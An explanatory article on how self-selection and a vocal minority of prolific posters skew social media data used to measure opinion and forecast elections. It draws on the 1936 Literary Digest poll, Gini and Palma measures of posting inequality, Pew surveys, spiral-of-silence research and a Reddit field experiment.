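# Self-selection and vocal-minority bias in social media data

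## The steps between a voter and a data point

Researchers, campaigns and journalists have often used social media posts to measure public opinion, and even to forecast elections. These posts are subject to self-selection, because people choose whether to post, for reasons that may be related to their opinions. They are also subject to vocal-minority bias, because a small share of users writes most of the posts on a subject. A forecast based on posts therefore counts the most active users many times and leaves out most voters. Pollsters had a similar problem long before the internet. In 1936, an American magazine collected 2.4 million straw ballots and predicted the wrong winner.

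An election forecaster wants to know how voters will divide between the candidates. Pollsters can't ask every voter, so they ask a sample. The textbook method is a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Suppose 10 million people will vote and a computer picks 1,000 of them at random. Each voter has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being picked, regardless of which candidate they support or how vocal they are. Each candidate's supporters therefore appear in the sample roughly in proportion to their numbers, and any difference between the sample and the electorate is due to chance.

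Statisticians can calculate how large an error that luck is likely to cause. If a candidate's true share is $p$ and the sample has $n$ people, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For an even race and 1,000 people, it is about 1.6 percentage points, and about 95 samples in 100 land within 3.1 points of the true share. People need not have equal chances of selection, as long as the pollster knows those chances. If rural voters had twice the usual chance, each rural answer counts half as much.

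Real polls are not true random samples, since many of the people a pollster picks never answer. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *The Xbox before its time* (2021) that every poll is a non-probability sample once nonresponse counts as part of the sampling. Still, a pollster knows who was picked and how many of them didn't respond, while a researcher working from a set of posts has no list of the people who could have posted but didn't.

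### Five steps

A voter can drop out of a social media dataset, or begin to count more or less than other voters, at five steps: whether they have an account, whether they post at all, whether they post about politics, how often they post, and whether the researcher's keywords and data access capture their posts. Ruth, 67, and Greg, 38, are hypothetical voters with one vote each in a race for governor. Ruth will vote for Hale, and Greg will vote for Hale's opponent, Dorsey.

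Both voters have an account on the same site, which already sets them apart from many others. Ruth is the less likely of the two to have one. In *Don't Turn Social Media Into Another 'Literary Digest' Poll*, Gayo-Avello (2011) studied about 20,000 people who had tweeted about the 2008 US presidential race on Twitter (now X), and found the ages of some 2,500 of them in public records. People aged 18 to 44 made up 78% of that group but 47% of voters, so people aged 45 and over were underrepresented. These figures date from Twitter's early days, when 11% of American adults online used it or a similar service. The skew also depends on the site. In 2014 Derek Ruths and Jürgen Pfeffer pointed out, in Carnegie Mellon University's *Using Social Media For Large Behavioral Studies Is Fast and Cheap*, that Instagram appealed especially to young adults, women and city dwellers, while women between 25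 and 34 dominated Pinterest.

Some people with social media accounts read often but rarely post, while others post every day. *Predicting Elections with Twitter* (Tumasjan, Sprenger et al., 2010) cites a market research count from June 2009 in which 71% of Germany's 1.8 million Twitter users had visited the site only once. *The silent majority speaks* (Wang, Niu et al., 2019) refers to studies in which more than 40% of social network users kept silent all or most of the time.

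A voter who uses social media must also choose to post about politics, and most posts are about other things. In *From Tweets to Polls*, O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2010) found that on a typical day in 2008 and 2009, only 0.1 to 0.5% of the Twitter messages they collected contained any one of their topic words, such as a candidate's name. This is also the step where a person's opinion can most easily affect whether they drop out. Yasseri and Bright (2013), in *Can electoral popularity be predicted using socially generated big data?*, suggest that because friends, relatives and colleagues read what a person posts, supporters of some parties may soften their views or keep quiet. A voter whose neighbours all support the rival candidate, for example, may post less about the election than one whose friends agree with her. Yu and Kak (2012), in *A Survey of Prediction Using Social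 Media*, use the example of tipping. Hardly anyone will publicly admit to leaving a mean tip, so posts about tips make diners look more generous than they are.

People who announce their votes on Twitter can be a lopsided sample of voters. On election day in 2008, a website called TwitVote asked people to tweet how they had voted, and about 2,000 of the users in Gayo-Avello's dataset did. In the seven states he analysed, between 77% and 98% of the declared votes went to Barack Obama, whose actual share there ranged from 44% to 62%. The data do not show whether John McCain's supporters were missing from Twitter or were there but silent.

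Suppose that after a televised debate Ruth does, for once, write a post about the race, while Greg writes 200 in the last month of the campaign. A researcher can use a user-weighted average, which counts each user once, or a post-weighted average, which counts each post once. Say ten people post about the race, and everyone except Greg writes one post. Six of them, including Ruth, back Hale, and the other four, including Greg, back Dorsey. Hale's share is 60% user-weighted (6 of 10 people) and 3% post-weighted (6 of 209 posts). Real accounts also differ widely in how much they post. In *Vocal Minority versus Silent Majority*, Mustafaraj, Finn and colleagues found accounts with one tweet and accounts with more than fifty in a week of tweets about a 2010 Senate race in Massachusetts. User-weighting removes Greg's advantage over Ruth, but it doesn't correct for people who are missing from the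 data because they have no account or never write about politics.

Last, the researcher has to find the posts, usually by picking keywords and collecting what the site's data interface returns. O'Connor and colleagues used "obama" and "mccain" for the 2008 race. Tumasjan and colleagues collected tweets that named a party in the German parliament or one of its prominent politicians, so a voter who wrote only about a new party outside parliament could not appear. Ruth's only post, "Well, she at least answered the question about the schools," names nobody, so the search misses it. Greg's posts all match because each one names both candidates. Without Ruth, Hale's user-weighted share falls from 60% to 56%.

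Limits on data access also affect whose posts are collected, and researchers may not see how. Gayo-Avello could collect at most 100 tweets per candidate, per county, per day, and only from a recent window. About half of the user profiles gave no usable location, and a search by place misses those users. O'Connor and colleagues did not systematically try to find out where their users lived, so their data could include people who had no vote in the election. Mustafaraj and colleagues noted that much political talk on Facebook takes place on private pages, which outside researchers cannot collect. Ruths and Pfeffer warned that sites that filter their data streams with their own algorithms can change those algorithms without notice.

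Small differences between two groups of supporters multiply at each step. Suppose an electorate splits 50–50, but Dorsey's supporters are 10% more likely than Hale's to have an account. Among those who remain at each step, they are also 10% more likely to post, to post about politics, and to match the keywords, and they write 10% more posts each. The ratio of Dorsey posts to Hale posts is then $1.1^5$, or about 1.61, so a tied race looks like 62 to 38. The gaps can also run in opposite directions and cancel, so a forecast from posts can be right by accident, and one success is weak evidence that the method will work at the next election.

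### The Literary Digest poll of 1936

The *Literary Digest*, a weekly magazine, correctly predicted the winner of every US presidential election from 1916 to 1932 by mailing out postcards and counting the replies. In 1936 it sent about 10 million, mostly to people listed in telephone directories and car registers, and nearly 2.4 million came back. The final tally, reproduced on the website History Matters, was 1,293,669 for the Republican, Alf Landon, and 972,897 for President Franklin Roosevelt. The editors printed the figures "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted". Landon's predicted share is reported as either 54% or 57% because, as Chance, Kerr and Palmer explain in *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*, he had 54% of all returned ballots and 57.1% of those for the two main candidates. Roosevelt won the election with 60.8% of the vote to Landon's 36.5%.

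A random sample of 2.4 million people would have a standard error of about 0.03 points. The *Digest* missed Roosevelt's share by nearly 20.

*“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* (Lusinchi, 2012) attributes most of the poll's error to who chose to reply. It uses a Gallup survey from May 1937 that asked people whether they had received a *Digest* ballot, whether they had returned it and how they had voted. After reweighting the answers to match the known results, Lusinchi put Roosevelt's share of the two-party vote at 56.6% among everyone on the mailing list and 42.9% among those who replied, compared with 62.5% in the election. The mailing list therefore accounts for 5.9 points of the error and the choice to reply for the other 13.7. Textbooks have long blamed the list, on the grounds that people with telephones and cars in the Depression were well off and Republican. Nearly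 a third of Landon's supporters returned their ballots, compared with only about a fifth of Roosevelt's. Landon's supporters replied at the higher rate in every occupational group, which Lusinchi explains by saying that opponents of Roosevelt's New Deal used the poll to register their anger.

The exact split is uncertain because it rests on 764 people's memories, and 64% of them said they had returned a ballot when the true rate was 24%. The political scientist Peverill Squire had earlier made a rougher calculation from the same survey, without the reweighting, and attributed 11 points to the list and 7 to the replies. Both men concluded that the *Digest* would have predicted a Roosevelt win if everyone on its list had answered.

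The mailing list did the work that account ownership does on a social media site, and mailing back the card corresponds to choosing to post about politics. In two respects the *Digest* was better off than someone with a file of tweets. It knew how many people it had asked, and it sent out its cards to named people, so that an enthusiast could not easily fill in 200. It had also asked how people voted in 1932, and Lohr and Brick (2017), in *Roosevelt Predicted to Win*, showed that weighting the replies by that answer would have pointed to a Roosevelt victory, though still with a large error. George Gallup, who was just setting up as a pollster, did not need the millions. According to DePaul University's *Forecasting the 1936 Presidential Election*, he surveyed 3,000 people and predicted that the *Digest* would give Roosevelt 44%, one point off the 43% it did give him. (Gallup's own polls were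 not probability samples either. His interviewers filled quotas for age, sex, income and so on, largely as they saw fit.)

### Why researchers turned to posts

Around 2010, social media posts looked attractive as a measure of public opinion. O'Connor and colleagues pointed out that a telephone poll of 1,000 people easily cost tens of thousands of dollars. They had a billion tweets from two years, which anyone with some programming skill could have gathered, and could take a new reading from them every day. Their sentiment scores tracked some polls of consumer confidence quite closely. In the same year, Tumasjan and colleagues reported that the number of tweets naming each German party had, by itself, reflected the 2009 election result. Yasseri and Bright later wrote that many people had hoped the sheer number of users would start to make up for their not being a cross-section of the public.

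In a 2011 paper, Gayo-Avello warned that social media research was on its way to repeating the failure of the *Digest* poll. One of his lessons was that "silence speaks volumes". If the people who say nothing come mostly from one side, the result can be far from reality, and it is very hard, perhaps impossible, to work out how many they are and what they think. In *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter* (2012), he reviewed the published attempts at election forecasting, listed self-selection among the field's main flaws, and wrote that it was "simply ignored".

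## How few people write most political posts

Accounts like Greg's, with 200 posts to Ruth's one, are common enough to dominate real collections of political posts. Mustafaraj and colleagues counted such accounts for the Massachusetts Senate race of January 2010, in which the Republican Scott Brown beat the Democrat Martha Coakley. They collected every tweet from 13 to 20 January that contained "coakley" or "scott brown", 234,697 tweets from 56,165 accounts, and sorted the accounts by how many of these tweets each had written.

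| Tweets per account | Accounts | Tweets | Share of accounts | Share of tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,817 | 32,817 | 58.4% | 14.0% |
| 2–4 | 15,165 | 38,844 | 27.0% | 16.6% |
| 5–9 | 4,259 | 27,505 | 7.6% | 11.7% |
| 10–49 | 3,350 | 66,252 | 6.0% | 28.2% |
| 50 or more | 574 | 69,279 | 1.0% | 29.5% |

The busiest 1% of accounts (574) wrote 29.5% of the tweets, more than twice as many as the 32,817 accounts that tweeted once. The busiest accounts averaged 121 tweets each in eight days, compared with about 4 for all accounts. One user sent 115 tweets urging people to join Brown's Facebook page. The busiest accounts also retweeted at twice the rate of the accounts that tweeted once.

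Mustafaraj and colleagues called the top group the vocal minority and the one-tweet group the silent majority. They chose most of the boundaries between groups by judgement, and an account with 49 tweets is hardly different from one with 50. Economists have the same difficulty separating rich from poor, so they use measures that cover the whole range.

### The Lorenz curve and the Gini coefficient

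A Lorenz curve for posts ranks accounts from least to most active and plots the share of posts written by the first 10% of accounts, the first 20%, and so on. If everyone posted equally, the first 20% of accounts would have written 20% of the posts, and the curve would be a straight diagonal. The more unequal the posting, the further the curve falls below the diagonal. In Massachusetts, the least active 58.4% of accounts wrote 14.0% of the tweets, the least active 85.4% wrote 30.5%, the least active 93.0% wrote 42.3%, and the least active 99.0% wrote 70.5%. The most active 1% wrote the remaining 29.5%.

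The Gini coefficient turns the sag into one number. It is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. As *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025) explains for comments on the discussion site Reddit, it is zero when activity is even and approaches one when a single user writes nearly everything. For grouped data like the Massachusetts table, the usual method is to join the known points with straight lines and add up the areas beneath them:

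$$G = 1 - \sum_{i} (F_i - F_{i-1})(L_i + L_{i-1})$$

Here $F_i$ is the share of accounts up to and including group $i$, $L_i$ is the share of tweets they wrote, and both start from zero. The five terms add up to 0.34, so $G$ is about 0.66. The true value must be higher, because the straight lines treat everyone within a group as equally active. The top group starts at 50 tweets and averages 121, so some of its members wrote far more than others.

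The average gap in tweet counts between two randomly chosen accounts is $2G$ times the mean, where $G$ is the coefficient. With a mean of 4.2 tweets, that gap is about 5.5 tweets, although the typical account wrote only one.

Kim and Noh (2025), in *Disproportionate Voices*, note that the Gini coefficient can be the same for two distributions with different shapes, and that it responds more to changes in the middle of the range than at the ends, where the vocal minority is. They therefore add the Palma index, which divides the share written by the top 10% by the share written by the bottom 40%. For the Massachusetts tweets the index is about 6.5, since the top 10% wrote roughly 62% and the bottom 40% just under 10%.

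Neither measure accounts for opinions. If the 574 accounts had divided between Brown and Coakley exactly as the other 55,591 did, a post-weighted average would still have been accurate. But when the coefficient is high, the result depends heavily on whether a few hundred people happen to resemble everyone else.

### Counting from people instead of posts

A keyword search finds only people who have posted. The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American research organisation, instead began with a survey. In late 2018 it questioned members of a panel that the polling company Ipsos had recruited by probability sampling. According to *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (Wojcik and Hughes, 2019), 3,649 panellists confirmed that they used Twitter and 3,293 of them gave their account names. After removing accounts that did not exist or belonged to institutions, the researchers looked up how often each of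 the remaining 2,791 people tweeted. The sample therefore included people who had opened an account but never tweeted.

The median user tweeted twice a month, while the median user in the most active tenth tweeted 138 times. This tenth wrote 80% of all tweets by American adults. VentureBeat's *Pew finds 69% of Twitter's most prolific users are Democrats* (2020) reported that the tenth's share was 92% in a 2020 update. The busiest tenth of Democrats tweeted 157 times a month and the busiest tenth of Republicans 79 times. An average weighted by posts would therefore count each of those Democrats about twice as heavily as each of those Republicans.

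Those figures cover tweets on every subject. Pew Research Center's *National Politics on Twitter* (2019) examined the 1.1 million tweets that 2,427 respondents with public accounts wrote between June 2018 and June 2019, a year that included the midterm elections. Researchers used a trained text classifier and a search for politicians' usernames to identify tweets about national politics. These made up 13% of the total, and 10% of users wrote 97% of the political tweets. Since 22% of American adults used Twitter, about 2% of adults wrote nearly all the political tweets.

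The 97% depends on what counted as politics. A tweet qualified if it mentioned national politicians, parties or institutions, or political acts such as voting, so a reply wishing a member of Congress a happy birthday counted. Tweets solely about state or local politics did not, nor did complaints about taxes that named no politician or party. The classifier could also miss irony and memes, but its results agreed fairly well with what people said about themselves. Among those who said they had tweeted about politics in the past month, 26% of tweets were political, compared with 2% among those who said they never had or had not done so recently. The sample size is a more serious limit. A tenth of 2,427 people is about 240, so a few extremely busy accounts could move the figure by a point or two, though hardly enough to change the overall finding.

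In the 2018 survey, people aged 50 and over were only 27% of Twitter's adult users, though they were about half of all adults. Yet they wrote 73% of the tweets about national politics. People aged 18 to 29 wrote 20% of all tweets but only 4% of the political ones. Averaging over users therefore gives older people too little weight, while averaging over political tweets gives them too much.

Pew also found, in the same year of tweets, that 6% of users wrote 73% of the tweets on national politics, a figure easily confused with the 97%. *A small group of prolific users* (Hughes, 2019) defines this group as people who wrote at least 10 tweets in the year and devoted at least a quarter of them to national politics. Someone who wrote 10 tweets, three of them political, belongs to it, but someone who wrote 5,000 tweets, 1,000 of them political, does not, because politics made up only 20%. The group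 is therefore not the 6% of users who wrote the most political tweets, and the 73% is not a point on the Lorenz curve. The 6% who wrote the most must have written at least 73% of the political tweets, because no other group of that size can have written more.

### Newer figures, other sites and other countries

Twitter has changed its name and owner since those studies, and Pew's later evidence on political posting comes from surveys. In March 2024, Pew surveyed 10,287 adult internet users about four sites. *How Americans Navigate Politics on TikTok, X, Facebook and Instagram* (McClain, Anderson and Gelles-Watnick, 2024) reports how many users of each site said at least some of what they saw there was political, and how many said the same of what they posted.

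| Site | See at least some politics | Post at least some politics |
|---|---|---|
| X | 74% | 14% |
| Facebook | 52% | 11% |
| TikTok | 45% | 7% |
| Instagram | 36% | 8% |

The answers show how many people post about politics but not how many posts they write, so they cannot be used to calculate a Gini coefficient. They also depend on what each person considers political. Even so, on every site, users who saw political content outnumbered those who posted it by at least four to one.

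More Americans discuss news privately online than in public. Tomasik and Shearer (2026), in *How Do Americans Engage With News Online?*, reported a Pew survey from the second half of 2025 that asked American adults what they had done online in the past week. It found that 56% had chatted about news or shared it privately, 45% had liked or saved posts about news, and 26% had publicly posted, shared or commented. Datasets of public posts leave out the private messages. Even the 26% overstates the share of people whose election posts a forecaster could observe, since news covers much more than elections and a single comment in the week was enough to be counted.

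In Britain, public posting of all kinds is becoming less common. According to the communications regulator Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship and online side hustles*, 49% of adult social media users actively post, share or comment, down from 61% in 2024.

Most TikTok videos also come from a minority of users. Pew Research Center found in 2024 that the most active quarter of American adults on the site made 98% of the public videos, and that about half of users had never posted one. The researchers again observed real accounts. According to RBR's *How U.S. Adults Use TikTok*, these belonged to 869 survey respondents who had volunteered their account names. The videos were on every subject, so the figures do not show what share of political videos the most active users made.

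In the largest count, Kim and Noh studied 260 million comments that 6.2 million users left between 2008 and 2020 on Naver News, South Korea's dominant news site. Because 87% of Koreans rely on Naver for online news, differences between commenters come mostly from choice rather than access. The top 10% of commenters wrote 50% of the comments, and the bottom half wrote 15%. The most active 1% wrote 24 to 31 times as many comments as the average commenter, very close to Massachusetts, where the top 1% wrote 29 times the average.

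Comments on Naver were most concentrated among a few users on political news, and within every subject they were more concentrated on the most-read articles. This inequality rose in the last weeks before the presidential election of 2012 and before the impeachment of President Park Geun-hye in 2016, then stayed high through the election of 2017. Forecasters therefore collect their data when the busiest users are writing the largest share of it. A language model trained to detect abuse classed 15% of the comments from the most active 1% of users as hateful, compared with 6% of those from the least active 40%.

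*Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms* (2026) compared several sites and found that writing was highly concentrated among a few users whatever the topic, most clearly on X and on Gab, a small site popular with the American far right. On Reddit, *Super-Linear Growth* found that comments became more concentrated as communities grew, though the increase slowed in the largest ones.

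### The production–consumption gap

Oswald, Schulz and colleagues (2025) reviewed this research in *The Tip of the Iceberg* and named the pattern the production–consumption gap. A small minority of very active users produces most political content, while the majority reads it and stays largely silent. They describe the gap as consistent across time, platforms and cultures, and the counts from Massachusetts, Pew's American samples and Naver fit this. The title refers to the visible part of public opinion, from which readers and researchers try to infer the rest.

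*What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* (Iyer, 2025) summarises three consequences that the review identifies. Users form a distorted picture of what other people think. Researchers who work from posts form the same distorted picture from more data. Their published findings can then mislead people who never use social media, including legislators. An election forecast based on posts is an example of the second consequence, and newspapers that report such a forecast contribute to the third.

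Oswald and colleagues accept that a few people have always done most of the talking, at town meetings as much as online, but they argue that social media gives these people much larger audiences and that ranking algorithms favour provocative posts. They also suggest that sites should display how many people viewed a post as well as how many shared it. A forecaster could then see how many people viewed a post without sharing it, but not whether they agreed with it or how they will vote.

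### What the counts miss

A study's measure of how unequally people post can depend more on whether it counts people who never post than on how people behave online. If a share $p$ of a population writes nothing and the people who do write have a Gini coefficient of $G$, the coefficient for the whole population is $p + (1-p)G$, because the silent people add a flat stretch at the start of the Lorenz curve. Kim and Noh mention the "90-9-1" rule, a popular but loosely tested claim that 90% of users only read, 9% contribute now and then and 1% write most of the content. If nine people had read about the Massachusetts race without tweeting for every one who tweeted, counting those readers would raise the coefficient from 0.66 to 0.97.

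In Pew's sample, 61% of users with public accounts never tweeted about national politics during the year. With those users included, the Gini coefficient is at least 0.89. Without them, it falls to at least 0.71, because the 10% of users who wrote nearly all the political tweets make up about a quarter of the remaining 39%. The lower figure is much closer to the one for Massachusetts, where the data included only people who had tweeted about the race.

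The meaning of "silent" also varies between studies. Mustafaraj and colleagues used it for accounts that tweeted about the race once in eight days, which was 58% of accounts. In Pew's data, 69% of users tweeted about national politics once or never, and 61% never did, so only about 8% tweeted exactly once. The 61% could not have appeared in the Massachusetts table, which included only accounts that had tweeted about the race. Pew separately counted "infrequent tweeters", who wrote fewer than five tweets on any subject in the year and made up 43% of users. Other figures are self-reported. AEI's *The Twitter Electorate Isn't the Real Electors* cites a 2020 Pew poll in which 70% of American social media users said they never or rarely posted about political and social issues. These figures all fall between 43% and 70%, but they describe different groups of people.

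Keyword searches can also miss posts from the most vocal users. Mustafaraj and colleagues found a conservative website that offered its members 30 lists with 2,758 ready-written tweets to paste into their own accounts. Many of the tweets accused left-wing groups of election fraud without naming either candidate, so the search for "coakley" and "scott brown" captured only the several dozen that contained Brown's name. The researchers could not tell how many members had taken part. The 29.5% may therefore understate how much of the wider argument about the election came from organised users.

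Many people also discuss politics in forums that aren't about politics. Rajadesingan, Budak and Resnick (2021), in *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)*, examined 2.8 billion Reddit comments from 2016 to 2019. They trained a classifier to recognise the language of political subreddits (Reddit's communities), then corrected its estimates using 10,000 comments labelled by human raters. About 49% (±3.6 points) of political comments were in subreddits where less than a quarter of the discussion was political. Most of these subreddits were small, and each contained only a little political discussion. Researchers who collect comments only from political subreddits therefore miss about half of the political comments, and the ones they miss are less hostile than the ones they collect.

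Political posts on Facebook also come from many kinds of pages. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, asked 1,115 American users which public pages and groups they followed, and collected about 193 million posts from a random tenth of those. Explicitly political pages supplied 16.3% of the political posts, news pages 43.7% and non-political pages 30.8%. The rest came from pages whose names gave no clear sign of their subject. Organisations run many of these pages, so the figures don't show how many ordinary people write political posts.

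## Why most people read and stay silent

Most people who see politics online write little or nothing about it, and whether their silence damages a forecast depends on the reason for it. Suppose 10,000 supporters of Hale and 10,000 supporters of Dorsey read about the governor's race on the same site. If 20% of each side post, a researcher finds 4,000 people, split evenly. The data are thinner than they could have been, but the average is right. If 20% of Dorsey's supporters post and only 10% of Hale's do, the researcher finds 3,000 people and Dorsey appears to lead by 67 to 33. In general, if Dorsey's true share is $p$ and the two sides post at rates $r_D$ and $r_H$, his share among the people who post is

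$$\frac{p\,r_D}{p\,r_D + (1-p)\,r_H}$$

This equals $p$ whenever the two rates are equal, however low they are. A cause of silence that affects both sides equally, such as a lack of time, only reduces the amount of data, but a cause that affects one side more biases the estimate, even if it counts each user once.

### Two accounts of silence

The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann gave the best-known explanation, the spiral of silence. According to AURA Lab's *spiral of silence*, she developed it after the West German election of 1965, when the two main parties were level in voting intentions but expectations about who would win swung sharply. In her account, people watch what others say and judge which side is ahead. Those who think they are outnumbered fear isolation and keep quiet. Their side then looks smaller than it is, which gives its remaining speakers more reason to stop. To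 test this, she asked survey respondents whether they would discuss a contentious issue with a stranger on a long train journey. People who felt their side was dominant were far more willing to talk.

Critics object that the theory relies too heavily on one motive, the fear of isolation. Noelle-Neumann did allow for exceptions, a "hard core" and an "avant-garde" who speak up even when outnumbered. If she is right about everyone else, silence biases any estimate of opinion against whichever side believes it is losing, even if that belief is wrong.

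In *Private Truths, Public Lies*, the economist Timur Kuran argues that a speaker weighs their stake in the issue, the effect on their reputation and the satisfaction of saying what they really think (see Rasmusen's 1998 review). One post will hardly change the result of an election, so the stake usually matters little and the choice depends mainly on reputation and sincerity.

Suppose Ruth prefers Hale, but most of her friends support Dorsey. If she says she backs Hale, she gains 3 units of satisfaction and loses 5 to her friends' disapproval, a net loss of 2. If she praises Dorsey, she gains 2 units of approval and loses 3 to discomfort at being insincere, a net loss of 1. Silence leaves her no worse off, so she stays silent. If her friends' approval were worth 4 units, she would gain 1 by praising Dorsey. Kuran calls such insincere praise preference falsification. Econlib's *the prevalence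 of preference falsification* quotes him as defining the term as choosing a public preference that differs from the private one.

Falsification distorts a forecast more than silence does. If Ruth says nothing, the data lose one Hale supporter. If she praises Dorsey, they also gain a false Dorsey supporter. The formula above assumes that people who post write what they think, so it does not cover this case.

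Kuran's account also explains why some outnumbered people speak. A passage of his quoted in *Quick Take* describes people who openly oppose a popular policy, knowing it will damage their reputation, because they value expressing their view. Someone who valued sincerity at 8 units would post in support of Hale among the same friends. The pro-Hale posts in the data would therefore come mainly from Hale's most committed supporters.

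### How often outnumbered people stay silent

Posts don't include the opinions people keep to themselves, so Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) surveyed members of political subreddits for *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*. They used a language model to propose contentious topics, each with two opposing views, and had active members check that the topics belonged in their communities. Eleven topics remained, including abortion, affirmative action and military spending. Participants chose the view they agreed with and estimated how much most members of the subreddit agreed with it. They then imagined a discussion in which nobody had yet expressed that view, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to post it from their main account.

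The final analysis used 439 answers from 58 people about 12 subreddits. When people thought they were in the minority, 72.1% of their answers were 4 or below, meaning they were not likely to post. In an earlier version of the paper, with 627 answers from 108 people about 33 subreddits, the figure was 72.6%. This figure alone exaggerates the effect of feeling outnumbered, because about half of the answers from people who thought they were in the majority were also 4 or below. People were roughly half as likely to post a view they thought unpopular as one they thought popular.

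That difference is large enough to distort an estimate badly. In a community split 60 to 40, if people in the minority are half as likely to post as people in the majority, they make up only 25% of those who post. A reader would see a three-to-one split instead of the real three-to-two split. Some of the minority who still post might then stop, as Noelle-Neumann's theory predicts.

Anonymity reduced the gap but did not close it. Reddit users can upvote comments anonymously, and participants were likely to upvote 83.0% of the views they thought popular and 65.4% of those they thought unpopular. They would also have upvoted about half of the unpopular views they were unwilling to post. Forecasters who can see votes as well as comments may therefore learn some of what silent members think.

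These answers describe what people expect to do in an imagined situation, and they come from only 58 people recruited through a paid survey site. The same paper includes a rough check against real behaviour. On r/politics, a large forum for American political news, 74.4% of the shared links leaned liberal, compared with 58.6% of surveyed active members. Self-silencing may explain some of that difference, but the forum accepts links only from approved news outlets, so some of it may come from what those outlets publish.

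Zhao and colleagues expected people with unpopular views to speak more freely where moderators removed more posts, since moderation should reduce abuse, but they found the reverse. Moderators might be removing posts because of their political views, or people might fear that they are. *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) suggests a third possible explanation, using a mathematical model in which users dislike even polite posts from the other side. Removing toxic posts leaves more attention for polite ones. An author from the larger group then gains mostly friendly readers, while an author from the smaller group gains mostly hostile ones and may stop writing. Moderators could therefore apply the same rule to both sides and still silence one of them. The model is purely theoretical, but it gives a reason to doubt that posts on a well-moderated forum fairly represent its members.

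### The Reddit field experiment

Researchers can survey people about staying silent or collect posts to see who speaks, but few studies do both with the same people. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) did so in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*. They recruited Americans through advertisements on Reddit, surveyed them, and randomly assigned 520 of them to six new private subreddits of about 87 members each. Nobody had a role or a reputation there yet, so the researchers could watch some members become lurkers and others become heavy posters.

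The discussions ran for four weeks, from 10 June to 5 July 2024. The researchers posted statements on 20 political issues, ten left-leaning and ten right-leaning, and surveyed members every week. Of the 520 members, 331 wrote a total of 5,819 comments and 189 wrote none. The most active member wrote 114.

To analyse these counts, the researchers used a two-part model known as a hurdle model. The first part estimates the probability $\pi$ that a person writes anything at all. The second estimates how much people write once they have written something. If $y$ is a person's number of comments, then

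$$P(y=0) = 1-\pi, \qquad P(y=k) = \pi\,\frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!\,(1-e^{-\lambda})} \quad \text{for } k \geq 1$$

The fraction is a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with zero excluded. A larger $\lambda$ means that people who comment write more comments. Characteristics such as a person's age or how toxic they find the group can each raise or lower $\pi$ and $\lambda$ separately.

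A single model of the average number of comments per person could miss an effect on how many people comment. If 100 people find a group pleasant and 80 of them write 10 comments each, the average is 8 comments per person. If another 100 find it toxic and 50 of them write 16 comments each, the average is also 8, although 30 more people are silent.

In the experiment, people who saw the discussions as toxic, or the other members as polarized, disrespectful or ill-informed, were more likely to write nothing. Among those who did write, people who saw toxicity, polarization and ignorance wrote more, and these three perceptions were the strongest predictors of how much they wrote. Men also wrote more than women and non-binary members, and people with a stronger interest in politics wrote more than those with less interest. No demographic characteristic significantly predicted who stayed silent.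 With posts from a group like this, an average weighted by user would represent men and women about equally, while one weighted by post would give men's views more influence.

Perceived toxicity depends on both how hostile a group was and how sensitive the person is. To separate the two, the researchers scored every comment with Perspective, an automated toxicity rater made by Google's Jigsaw unit, and averaged the scores for each community. The averages were only weakly related to what members perceived (a correlation of 0.15), and perceptions still predicted participation after the researchers removed the part that the scores explained. They concluded that both a group's tone and a person's sensitivity to it matter. The evidence for sensitivity is stronger because the study covered only six communities. Among active members, participation could also affect perceived toxicity, because people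 who comment more get into more arguments and so have more chance to encounter hostility.

Contrary to what the spiral of silence predicts, commenters who saw a wider gap between their own views and the group's wrote more. This can fit Kuran's account if the outnumbered people who speak are those who care most about being sincere. But the groups were mostly liberal and largely like-minded, so few members can have been heavily outnumbered.

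### Paying people to post

In two of the six communities, members could earn $2 for each day they wrote at least one serious comment, up to $40. In two others, the researchers reminded members to be civil, respectful and on topic, and switched on Reddit's automatic filters. The last two had neither. Payment significantly lowered the Gini coefficient of commenting, a measure of inequality, but participation remained very unequal. "There was some change, but not a huge one," Oswald said in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Inequalities in online discourse*.

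The civility reminder did not make participation more equal or comments less toxic. An earlier version of the paper reported that it made comments more toxic, but the published analysis, which allows for differences between communities, does not support that finding. Comments were mild everywhere, averaging 0.11 on Perspective's scale from 0 to 1, so a reminder had little to improve. The researchers did not remove or penalise uncivil comments, so the result does not show whether enforcing civility rules would get lurkers to participate.

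People whose earlier comments had received more upvotes than downvotes were more likely to comment the next day, and wrote more when they did. The researchers had not planned this analysis and did not assign the votes at random, so better writers may have both received more upvotes and been more motivated to comment. If approval does encourage people to comment, it will bias the data wherever members upvote opinions they share, because people who hold the majority opinion will receive more approval.

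The experiment had two communities for each treatment, so it could detect only large effects on a whole group, and the researchers observed that communities that look alike at first can quickly diverge. More than half of the participants said they were very interested in politics, and most had a degree. They knew that researchers were watching, and their comments were longer and less toxic than the ones they wrote elsewhere on Reddit. People who care little about politics were largely absent, though they are part of any electorate. Because the groups were like-minded, the experiment also could not show whether hostility silences one party's supporters more than another's or puts off both equally, which would reduce the amount of data without tilting it toward either party.

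### Knowledge and posting

Well-informed people may be quieter too. Waeterloos (2026) surveyed 2,520 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, in December 2023. Respondents reported how often they saw political topics on social media and how often they posted, commented or otherwise took part. They also answered eight multiple-choice questions about recent events, such as where the COP28 climate conference was held. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), respondents averaged 3.57 for seeing posts about international politics and war, and 1.76 for posting or sharing something political.

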